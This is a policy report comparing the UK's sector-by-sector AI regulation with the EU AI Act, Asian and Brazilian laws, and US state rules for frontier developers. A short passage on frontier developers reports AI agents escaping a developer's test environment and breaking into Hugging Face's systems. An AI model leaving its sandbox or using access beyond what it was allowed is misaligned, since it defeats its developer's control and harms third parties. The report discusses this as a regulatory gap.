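In early 2024 the UK government asked 14 bodies, ranging from the Bank of England to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. It encouraged each one to describe the AI risks in its field, what it was doing about them, whether it had the right skills, and what it would do over the next year. Ministers let each regulator decide the form and substance of its plan, which made the plans hard to compare. The exercise also left out fields with no regulator, such as recruitment.

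Some of the replies discussed funding. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, for example, reported that its entire annual budget had remained at £17.1 million since 2016.

In February 2024, ministers had offered regulators £10 million to develop skills and tools (PublicTechnology's *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators’ AI expertise* (2024)). DSIT later told MPs, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that it was still working out how to allocate the money and would spend it over two financial years. Split equally among the 14 bodies, the money would give each about £714,000, or £357,000 a year, perhaps enough for four or five specialists. On the same day as the £10 million, the government announced £80 million for nine AI research hubs.

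In its May 2024 report *Governance of artificial intelligence*, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient", particularly compared with the UK revenues of leading AI developers. It asked for further support, to be agreed with the regulators.

The amounts announced since then are smaller. In September 2025 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum received £800,000 for its library of guidance (DRCF, 2025), and ministers offered regulators £2.7 million (UK government, *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*). The two sums total at most £3.5 million, about a third of the 2024 promise. The ministers' announcement also included an £11 million fund for companies that develop tools for checking AI systems.

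The purpose of the money had also changed. The 2024 fund was for regulators to address the risks and opportunities of AI in their fields. Greenberg's *UK Offers £2.7M to Regulators for AI Training and Adoption* describes the 2025 money as support for regulators to pilot their own AI systems, and names Ofgem, the Civil Aviation Authority and the Office for Nuclear Regulation among the recipients. Software that helps a nuclear inspector get through paperwork may be well worth buying, but it does little to help the inspector judge whether a power station's AI is safe.

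In January 2026 the technology secretary wrote to 19 regulators, five more than in 2024, and asked for plans on enabling safe AI-powered innovation, according to a written answer by Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister. The 2024 request had focused mainly on risks and skills.

### The forum and the innovation office

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum is the part of the system that comes closest to coordination in practice. Its AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot that opened in spring 2024, took questions from companies whose products fell under more than one member regulator's remit. A company could describe its product once and get a single answer, instead of asking the data protection and financial regulators separately and reconciling their replies.

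Narayan cited the forum in January 2026 as evidence that regulators already collaborate extensively. They do, but ten of the 14 bodies that received the 2024 letter are not members, including the medicines regulator, the workplace safety regulator and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Because the Commission is not a member, the forum cannot by itself resolve the bank's dilemma over whether to record applicants' ethnicity.

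The government created the Regulatory Innovation Office within DSIT in October 2024 to get new technologies approved faster. The office also runs the AI Capability Fund, which paid for the forum's library. It can press regulators to move faster and can fund projects that help them do so, but it cannot overrule them. It does not replace the risk team, because an office set up to remove delays will naturally look for rules that are too strict before it looks for missing ones.

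### How a regulatory sandbox works

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under supervision while some rules are relaxed for a limited time. In an advisory sandbox, regulators help a company understand the existing rules but leave them all in force. The government wants new powers because a regulator can sometimes waive a rule it wrote itself but cannot waive an Act of Parliament.

The proposal began as the AI Growth Lab. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence open from October 2025 to January 2026, described a sandbox covering the whole economy, for AI products that current regulation hinders. DSIT had not decided who would run it. One option was a central lab, and the other was to give each sandbox a lead regulator, with regulators forming groups for products that crossed sectors, as the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI Growth Lab* explains.

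The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 extended the idea beyond AI. The Regulating for Growth Bill would put sandboxes on a statutory footing for emerging technologies generally, and the speech mentioned no plans for further regulation of AI, as Osborne Clarke noted. In July the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) set out what a business could expect. Suppose the law required a pharmacist to check every repeat prescription, and a company wanted its software to approve the simplest ones alone. The process would go roughly as follows:

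1. The government identifies the pharmacist rule as a barrier and makes legislation to create a sandbox in which the rule can be relaxed.
2. The company applies. Each sandbox has its own conditions for entry.
3. The company and the regulators agree the scope and safeguards, for example ten pharmacies, six months and a short list of medicines.
4. The software approves real prescriptions while the regulators monitor it. They can pause or stop the trial if risks emerge.
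5. The regulators and the company collect evidence, such as how the software's error rate compares with that of pharmacists.
6. The government publishes the findings and decides whether to ask Parliament to change the rule for everyone.

This is a better way to reform a rule than guessing, and the last step gives it an advantage over an advisory sandbox, where a successful trial leaves the obstacle in place. But a small trial provides little evidence about rare harms. If the software made a dangerous mistake once in every 10,000 prescriptions, there would be about a 74% chance of no such mistakes in a trial of 3,000. The government could then change the rule for the whole country based on a clean record that was mostly luck. A careful government would keep monitoring after the change, or require a much larger trial where mistakes could kill.

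Critics have also asked which laws a sandbox could suspend. In the House of Lords in March 2026, the Liberal Democrat Earl Russell asked whether safety obligations would be among the "red lines" that nobody could modify (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the lab would have built-in safeguards. The July guidance lists time limits, oversight and clear responsibilities, but no law that is off limits, so the wording of the bill will matter more than these assurances.

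Another objection is that the bill is too modest. In Long Finance's *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, an author who spent three years on proposals for a broader Regulators Bill accepts the government's complaint that regulation is complex, risk averse and slow to adapt. But the author expects only one of the bill's two main measures to help, and doubts that it will be enough.

The sandbox powers are not yet law. In July 2026, two months after the King's Speech, the government still described them as powers it would seek and was consulting industry on how the programme should work.

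### The reorganisation of July 2026

Burnham abolished DSIT within days of taking office. The government explained in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that technology was not a separate sector of the economy and that it wanted to put DSIT's functions where they could have the most direct effect. AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the others. Online safety went to the culture department, and science and innovation went to an enlarged business department.

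Narayan became the first British AI minister to attend Cabinet (Stanciuc, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*, 2026), though he is not a full member. The government also set up an AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, with a prime ministerial adviser, Jade Leung, to support the taskforce. Leung stepped back from the role at the end of September for personal reasons and became the taskforce's security adviser. A successor was to follow "in due course" (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

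Moving AI policy to the centre could make coordination easier. The journalist James Ball (2026) recalls in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the Government Digital Service modernised public websites in the 2010s partly because the Cabinet Office could pressure reluctant departments. DSIT was only three years old and lacked that power. A minister who attends Cabinet can at least raise disputes between departments in front of the prime minister.

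But Ball's main conclusion was that AI policy was the most fragmented part of the reorganisation. The business department would oversee AI adoption and emerging technologies, the culture department would run the government's AI incubator, and it was unclear how much of this Narayan would supervise from day to day. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, told him that people in tech policy would have to speak to three times as many officials as before. Another consultant had given up on getting any work done before September or October.

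Some of that disruption will pass. The bigger problem for the sectoral approach is that nobody clearly took over coordinating regulators. The government gave the taskforce responsibility for overall AI strategy and for the opportunities AI offers for growth, prosperity and public services. In its published account of the changes, it did not state where the cross-sector risk team or the Regulatory Innovation Office would go. Officials may have settled this internally, but a regulator that found a gap in its powers in August 2026 could not have learned from that account whom to tell.

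### Stronger and weaker coordinators

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed giving the central functions to a statutory body. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill would have required ministers to create an AI Authority. The authority would have assessed risks across the economy, scanned for new ones, looked for gaps in regulators' responsibilities, supported sandboxes and promoted compatibility with foreign rules. This list closely follows the white paper's. The main difference is that the functions would have been set in law, so neither ministers nor the authority could have dropped one unless Parliament changed the law. The authority would also have had to ensure that regulators took account of AI and took a consistent approach, and it would have accredited independent AI auditors.

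The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the election. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025. A private member's bill that has not passed lapses at the end of a session, so the second version fell before the new session opened in May 2026. The bill left the authority's budget and powers to compel largely to later regulations. Even with a statutory basis, an authority with a staff of thirty might have coordinated regulators little better than DSIT did.

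India's electronics and IT ministry published non-binding AI governance guidelines in November 2025. They recommend relying on existing laws for now and leaving enforcement to sector regulators. An AI Governance Group of ministries and regulators would set the overall direction. An expert committee would advise it, and the country's safety institute would supply technical work. The group would be similar to the steering committee that DSIT promised in 2024, but with a wider membership and more explicit support from specialists.

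Australia went further in relying on existing laws and regulators. In September 2024 its government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, such as testing and human oversight, but the National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped them. Under the plan, a new safety institute would monitor risks and advise on gaps. This model depends heavily on regulators acting on the institute's advice, which they have no general duty to do.

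Brazil's bill, PL 2338/2023, proposes the strongest coordinator of the four. It would create a national system for AI regulation in which existing regulators keep responsibility for their sectors and the data protection authority, the ANPD, coordinates them. In sectors without a regulator, the ANPD could make AI rules and punish breaches itself. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies must also approve it.

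That residual power addresses a problem that none of the UK's central functions could solve. If British officials had finished their risk register and found that hiring tools were rejecting good candidates on a large scale, they would still have needed a regulator to act, and no regulator has overall responsibility for recruitment. Under the Brazilian bill, the ANPD could act without waiting for new legislation. To do this well alongside its existing data protection work, it would need specialists in recruitment and every other field without its own regulator.

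## Dedicated AI laws and how they compare with sector regulation

Brazil's bill would leave most rules to existing regulators and let one authority fill the gaps. The EU's AI Act instead sets rules that apply across sectors. It defines AI, bans a few uses and attaches duties to a longer list of uses. South Korea and Japan have also passed dedicated AI laws, but both require much less of companies.

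### How the AI Act classifies a use

Under the EU's AI Act, a company first has to work out whether its software counts as AI. The text that the Council of the European Union published in 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A credit scorecard falls outside the Act if a bank's staff wrote every rule, such as ten points off for a missed payment, but a model that learned from past loans falls inside. Logistic regression, a statistical method that lenders have used for decades, is harder to place, because the European Commission's guidelines exclude some simple techniques without drawing a clear line.

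The company's location matters less. The Act applies to a London bank that scores applicants in France, even if the software runs in London.

The next step is to check the eight practices that have been banned since February 2025. They include emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for faces to build a recognition database, as Clearview AI did. The ban on "social scoring" could apply to a lender that marked people down for behaviour unrelated to credit, such as political posts, but scoring them on income and repayment record is lawful.

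A ninth ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Legislators added it through the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that also postponed the high-risk rules. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a company breaks the ban if it sells a system made for this purpose, or if its system foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. Unlike the Online Safety Act, the ban treats a standalone chatbot and one built into a social network alike, because it does not depend on whether users can share the images with each other.

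If no ban applies, the company checks whether the system is high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and sector law already requires an outside body to check the product. The software in a surgical robot is an example. A system can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and the courts. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the list, but detecting fraud is exempt. The creditworthiness entry applies only to natural persons, so it doesn't cover models that score companies.

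A system on the list can still avoid the class if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting application forms into folders. The bank cannot use this exception for its scoring model, because it never applies to systems that profile people, and predicting whether someone will repay a loan is profiling.

### The bank's duties

The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both. If it buys the model instead, it is normally only a deployer, but it also becomes a provider if it substantially modifies the system or puts its own name on it.

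As provider, the bank has to identify the risks the model poses to people's rights and test the model against metrics it chose in advance. It has to check that the training data are relevant and representative, and examine them for bias. It must document the design, build in automatic logging, and ensure that a person can understand and override the model's output. The bank then assesses the model against these requirements, signs a declaration, attaches the CE conformity mark and enters the model in a public EU database. If the model later causes a serious incident, which can include a breach of anti-discrimination law, the bank generally has 15 days to report it.

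The deployer's duties, listed in the European Commission's *Article 26*, concern daily use. The bank must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, keep logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. If it has reason to think that the model endangers people's rights, it must stop using the model and notify the provider and the authorities. Smuha notes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* that lenders must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using such a system. The assessment must describe who the system's decisions could harm, how, and what the lender would do about it.

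The European Banking Authority compared the EU AI Act with existing financial law and told the European Commission that the existing law already addressed key requirements of the Act, according to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*. The Act treats banks that comply with banking law as meeting some of its duties.

| Duty | What EU law already required | What the AI Act adds |
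|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Banking law requires sound internal governance | Little: compliance with banking law counts, except for risk management, monitoring after release and incident reports |
| Monitoring the model in use | Banking law requires internal controls | Almost nothing: compliance with banking law counts |
| Telling the applicant | Data protection law covers decisions made solely by machine | The duty also applies when the model only assists a loan officer |
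| Explaining a refusal | Data protection and consumer credit law give rights to an explanation | A right to learn what part the AI played, where other EU law gives no such right |
| Assessing the effect on people | Data protection law requires an impact assessment for risky processing | A wider assessment, which can refer back to the first one |
| Checking training data for bias | Equality law forbids discriminatory results | A duty to look for bias before anyone complains |
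| Conformity assessment, CE mark and registration | Nothing comparable for a scoring model | Entirely new |

The row on bias is probably the most useful for applicants, who cannot detect bias from a single refusal. The Act requires checks for bias while the model is being built. It also eases the British bank's dilemma over recording ethnicity. The amended Act allows companies, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Companies must restrict access to these data and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

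The EU also goes further than British law by requiring the bank to tell applicants about the model even if a loan officer makes the final decision. EU data protection law was already stricter on this point than it looks, because in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

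The Act also gives the bank a right to some help from its suppliers, which British financial regulators mostly cannot demand. If the bank turns someone else's general-purpose system into a loan scorer, the bank becomes the provider, but the original developer must hand over documentation, disclose known failures and allow access for testing. The developer can avoid this duty by stating clearly that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many developers could add this to their terms, and a bank that ignored it would have to find any flaws itself.

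### Self-assessment, standards and fines

The bank carries out the conformity assessment of its own model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, explains that third-party assessment applies to some biometric systems and to products for which sector law already requires it. A British manufacturer of a riskier medical device therefore faces an outside check that a French bank with a scoring model does not.

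The bank's assessment depends on technical standards because the Act states its requirements in general terms. For example, training data must be "sufficiently representative", but the Act gives no figure. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards that turn such phrases into procedures. A standard counts as harmonised once the EU has published its reference in the Official Journal, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. A company may use another method, but must then show that the method is good enough.

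The first harmonised standard, which covers quality management, appeared in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline. The others were still under development. The first standard is of limited help to banks, because they already largely meet the quality management duty by complying with banking law.

The maximum fine depends on the breach. It is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for breaking most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. The higher of the two figures applies to large companies and the lower to small firms. No authority can fine the bank over its high-risk duties until those duties begin.

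### Who enforces the Act

The European Commission's *Article 74* makes the national financial supervisor responsible for enforcing the EU AI Act when a regulated financial institution uses high-risk AI in direct connection with its financial services. If a French or Irish bank's model breaks the Act, the authority that investigates may therefore be one the bank already knows. A member state can choose another authority if it ensures coordination. Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduces a recital that lets financial supervisors do this work within their existing procedures. The supervisor can obtain the full training data and documentation, and the source code if those prove insufficient.

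The EU's central AI Office supervises many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. The amendments widened that role but excluded financial institutions' systems where the financial supervisor is in charge. Similarly, the authorities that already check regulated products such as lifts or medical devices normally enforce the Act for those products too. The EU has therefore centralised the rules much more than the enforcement. A bank in Dublin and a bank in London could both face a financial supervisor over a biased model, but the Dublin bank's supervisor would have a specific set of AI duties to enforce.

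Other sectors need new arrangements, and many governments have been slow to make them. Each state had to appoint its authorities by 2 August 2025. In March 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 states on the Commission's list of national contact points. By 17 June, the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had designated both a market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that carry out third-party checks:

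| Status in June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both authorities designated | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Draft law, announcement or one authority | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither authority designated | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

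The states that have decided on a structure have made very different choices. Cyprus gave every role to its communications commissioner, while Ireland split market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. The Dutch draft law would use ten sector authorities, including the central bank and the financial markets regulator.

### Why the high-risk rules are late

The high-risk duties were due to apply to the bank from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In the amending regulation, legislators gave as the main reasons that the technical standards were late and that the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing products were late too. Under the original date, companies would have had to prove compliance without agreed methods, and in some countries there would have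 been no authority to prove it to.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have tied when the rules apply to the availability of standards and guidance, with the two later dates as a backstop. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. These are easier for companies to plan around, but the rules could again take effect before the standards are ready.

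Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased with the extra time, although from August they still had to tell customers when they were talking to a chatbot. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they postpone those demands. Digital rights groups, by contrast, attacked the wider package as a retreat from protections that Europeans had only just won.

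The delay could have effects well beyond 2027, because the Act exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new date until their design changes significantly. If the bank introduces its model in November 2027, it can keep using it, and install more copies, without the new duties. This gives the bank a reason to keep an old model longer than it otherwise would. Lawyers will probably argue about whether retraining the model on newer loans counts as a significant design change. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case.

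Authorities have consequently done little to enforce the rules on uses, and none appears to have announced a fine under them. When the Grok reports appeared in January 2026, the EU's general AI law was already partly in force, but the Commission, like Ofcom, had to begin with a law on online platforms. It opened its case against X under the Digital Services Act.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. It supports the industry, for example by helping with data centres and training data, and imposes a short set of duties. The science ministry administers it across all sectors.

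The Act's main category is "high-impact" AI, which resembles the EU's high-risk class. It includes health care, energy, transport, hiring and loan screening, so the bank's model would also be regulated as high-impact in South Korea. Companies that develop such AI, or offer products and services based on it, must manage its risks, have a person oversee it and document this work. They must also be able to explain its results as far as technically possible. A company unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the ministry. Providers of generative AI must tell users that they are using it and label its output. The Act also sets a separate duty for models trained with very large amounts of compute. It doesn't ban any uses of AI outright.

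The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct or stop a violation. For a large bank, such an order would matter much more than a fine, which is capped at 30 million won (about $20,000). Only a few breaches can lead to a fine, including failing to disclose the use of AI and failing to obey an order.

The first year has been mostly preparation. The ministry opened a help desk and promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so none were likely before January 2027. Shortly before the law took effect, a survey by the Startup Alliance, a Korean industry body, found that only 2% of AI start-ups had a formal plan to comply. The start-ups complained that the definitions were vague. South Korea's human rights commission also objected to the vagueness, but it feared that unclear definitions of high-impact AI would leave people without protection.

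Korea's credit information law already let people ask for an explanation of an automated credit assessment and object to it before the Act. As in the EU, the general AI law adds to sector law that is often more specific about what customers can do.

### Japan's AI law

Japan's 2025 AI law is central in that it creates a central body and a national plan, but it leaves binding rules for companies to other statutes. The body, the AI Strategic Headquarters, is led by the prime minister and includes every minister. It started work in September 2025, when the law took full effect. That December, the Cabinet adopted the first basic plan and the government issued guidelines on the proper use of AI.

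The law imposes no fines, so the government has to rely on requests, publicity and other statutes. An early case came in January 2026, when the government asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from making sexualised images of real people. Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for AI, said Japan would consider legal measures if the company did not improve. X restricted the feature that month, but several countries were pressing it at the same time, so the case is weak evidence of what a Japanese request would achieve alone.

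A Japanese bank that scores applicants has no checklist comparable to Annex III of the EU AI Act. In a March 2025 discussion paper, Japan's financial regulator relied mainly on existing rules and warned banks about the risk of not adopting AI. Although Japan's parliament passed its AI law, the law's everyday effect on companies is closer to that of the UK's white paper than to that of the AI Act.

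### Coverage and expertise

The European Commission's best argument for a central law is that it covers uses of AI that fall between sectors. In its public guide to the AI Act, the Commission says that existing legislation gives some protection, but not enough for the particular problems of AI. Recruitment supports the argument because no British regulator fully covers it, while the AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk whether a supermarket or a law firm buys it.

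Supporters of the sectoral approach can reply that a list has gaps too. Annex III includes the pricing of life and health insurance but omits car insurance. It also had no entry for nudification apps, and legislators had to add a ban after the harm had become common. Britain's Equality Act doesn't list technologies, so it applies to a biased car insurance model even if nobody foresaw one. This is a good reason to keep general laws but a weaker reason to have no AI law, because the EU kept its equality and data protection laws when it passed the AI Act. The central approach therefore has broader coverage, at least on paper.

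The UK government's strongest argument for sector regulation is expertise. A financial supervisor already knows how lenders assess risk and what a reasonable refusal looks like, while a new AI authority would have to learn this. The EU has largely accepted the point by making financial supervisors the enforcers. For machinery, EU legislators went further and moved the detailed AI requirements into the existing machinery law, stating in the amendments that "it is appropriate to move to a sectoral approach". The Commission must write these requirements, which must protect people as well as the AI Act would and apply by August 2028.

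One argument for a central AI regulator is that sector experts don't necessarily understand machine learning. The American lawyer Andrew Tutt argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) for a single federal agency, partly because complex algorithms raise similar technical problems in every field. Few people can trace a bias in a credit model to its source, and a country that divides them among 14 regulators may end up with one or two in each. But regulators can combine sector and technical expertise. A financial supervisor, for example, could lead a case and borrow engineers from a central team, roughly as India's guidelines propose.

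### Consistency and speed

A single law should give similar cases similar treatment. The Council of the European Union's text gives this as a reason for the Act, noting that some countries were already considering their own AI rules and that differences between them could split the European market. A company that sells hiring software in 27 countries gains from having one definition of high-risk and one set of documents.

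Enforcement may undo part of that gain. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that, one week before the August 2025 deadline, draft plans for market surveillance were fragmented and most states were behind schedule. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, a database from the Irish research centre ADAPT, is meant to help companies and citizens find the right authority. If a Cypriot communications commissioner and the Dutch central bank examine the same scoring model, they will apply the same article but may expect different evidence. Harmonised standards could narrow the difference. Britain has fewer authorities to coordinate, but they work under different statutes, so they can disagree about the rule as well as the evidence.

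The UK government argued in 2023 that principles without statutory force could adapt as the technology changed. Regulators can change guidance in weeks and publish an example without anyone's permission. An EU amendment, by contrast, has to pass through the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to publication, even with an urgent deadline, and came into force six days before the rules it postponed would have begun.

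The sectoral approach has a weaker record since then. The ICO's guidance on automated decisions was still a draft six months after the new British rules took effect. The response to nudification is a fairer comparison, because both sides needed new legislation. Britain's ban on nudification tools received Royal Assent in April 2026, about three months before the EU published its own. But the EU's ban has covered standalone chatbots since December 2026, and British regulations to bring those under Ofcom are not due until 2027. A country with sectoral regulation can act faster by issuing guidance when an existing law already covers the harm, but otherwise it also has to pass new legislation.

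The European Commission can also use a quicker procedure to add new uses to Annex III, provided they fall within its eight existing areas and neither Parliament nor the Council objects. Car insurance might qualify as an essential service, but covering a harm in a new area would still require a legislative amendment.

### What the rules cost

Raposo's complaint about overregulation is partly about cost. The Commission's 2021 proposal estimated that compliance would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a €170,000 high-risk system, plus another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A study for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost much more, between €193,000 and €330,000. A large bank already has most of such a system, so it pays closer to the first estimate, while a ten-person start-up that sells scoring software may face the second.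 The rules are therefore a greater burden for new suppliers than for the banks that buy from them, although the amended Act lets small firms use simpler forms and procedures.

The sectoral approach has costs that are harder to count. A British bank pays lawyers to work out how several existing laws apply to one model, and a company that sells to hospitals, schools and banks has to do this for each sector. One detailed law could be cheaper for such a company than three vague ones, but only if the standards arrive. European firms currently have the detailed law without most of the standards, so they face nearly all the disadvantages of both approaches. A bank that operates in one sector and knows its supervisor well would probably still prefer the British arrangement, and the relief that Clancy reported among European banks is consistent with this.

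### Resistance to capture

A regulator is "captured" when it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Sector regulators are vulnerable to capture because they deal with the same companies for decades and recruit from them. A central AI authority would at least not have these ties to industries such as banking.

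A single AI regulator would deal regularly with a handful of very large AI companies. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed in 1999 that dividing powers between regulators can make collusion with a company harder, because each regulator has only part of the information and less to offer. By that reasoning, an AI developer would find it easier to win over one authority than the FCA, the ICO and Ofcom together. The argument is strongest when the regulators have separate powers over the same company. Dividing powers offers little protection where only one regulator, or none, has jurisdiction.

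Recent cases suggest that pressure reaches both systems by other routes. In January 2025 British ministers, who wanted regulators to do more for growth, replaced the chair of the competition authority with a former head of Amazon's UK business. The authority's independence did not prevent this, and a growth duty with ministerial steers would give the government another way to influence regulators. In the EU, companies can exert influence through the technical standards. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found in 2025 that more than half the members of the European committee writing them came from companies or consultancies. Some of that is unavoidable, because most engineers who understand these systems work for the firms that build them. But the committee's choices will determine how much bias a "sufficiently representative" dataset may contain, and a bank that follows its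 standards will be presumed to comply with the law.

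## Rules for the developers of frontier models

The companies in the examples so far mostly use AI. A much smaller group develops the frontier models they rely on, and these are hard to regulate sector by sector because one model serves every sector. The same model might help a bank score loans, summarise patients' notes for a hospital and write software for an electricity company. A flaw from its training would affect all three, but none of their regulators could order the developer to retrain the model.

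Some risks also arise inside the developer before any product exists. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, left the company's test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In a September letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked what reporting requirements applied to such an incident and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

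It is hard to name a British regulator that would have been responsible if this had happened in London, because no bank, hospital or broadcaster was involved. The Information Commissioner's Office could investigate if the agents had reached personal data. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to break into a computer, but only if the offender knows the access is unauthorised, which is difficult to show when software has acted against its developer's wishes. Either response would come after the incident, and nobody had the job of checking beforehand that the test environment was secure.

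The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would miss these risks.

### The EU's duties for model providers

The EU AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, give businesses that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, including through adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce its risks across the EU. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

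The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. A common estimate is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text). Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than four times the EU's threshold but less than half the 10^26 that American state laws use.

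The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold, or after it becomes clear that the model will reach it. The notification can therefore be due while the model is still in training. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides.

Most of the detail is in the optional code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer writes a framework that sets out how much risk it will accept. The developer must consider four kinds of risk: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. It tests the model, compares the results with its own limits, and sends the AI Office a report before release. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft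 and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign still has the duties but must show in another way that it fulfils them.

The developer therefore chooses the limits, although the AI Office can challenge them. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself, if necessary by accessing its source code. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. No British body has these statutory powers. The AI Office has had them for only four months and appears not to have used the strongest. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

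The EU rules cover a developer's internal work less completely. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Once a company intends to sell a model, the duty to manage systemic risk also covers the model's earlier development, but a model that a company keeps for its own researchers may never come under the Act. Whether a developer had to report an incident like the one at Hugging Face would depend on whether the model was on the EU market and on how lawyers interpreted "serious incident". The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but its drafters were thinking mainly of attacks on the model rather than attacks by it.

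### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law of this kind. It came a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and it is much milder than that bill. It mainly requires developers to disclose what they do about catastrophic risk, rather than making them liable for catastrophes. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

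New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern and take effect at the start of 2027. New York has put its enforcement office inside the Department of Financial Services, so a sector regulator for banks and insurers will also oversee frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster identifies SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

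| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Deadlines | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP, or one that the Commission designates | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Notify the Commission within two weeks. Under the code, report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
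| California SB 53 | A model above 10^26 FLOP. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, protect whistleblowers | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Register with the state, publish a safety framework, report incidents | Report incidents within 72 hours. In force from 1 January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
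| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus an annual independent audit | In force from the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Civil penalties |

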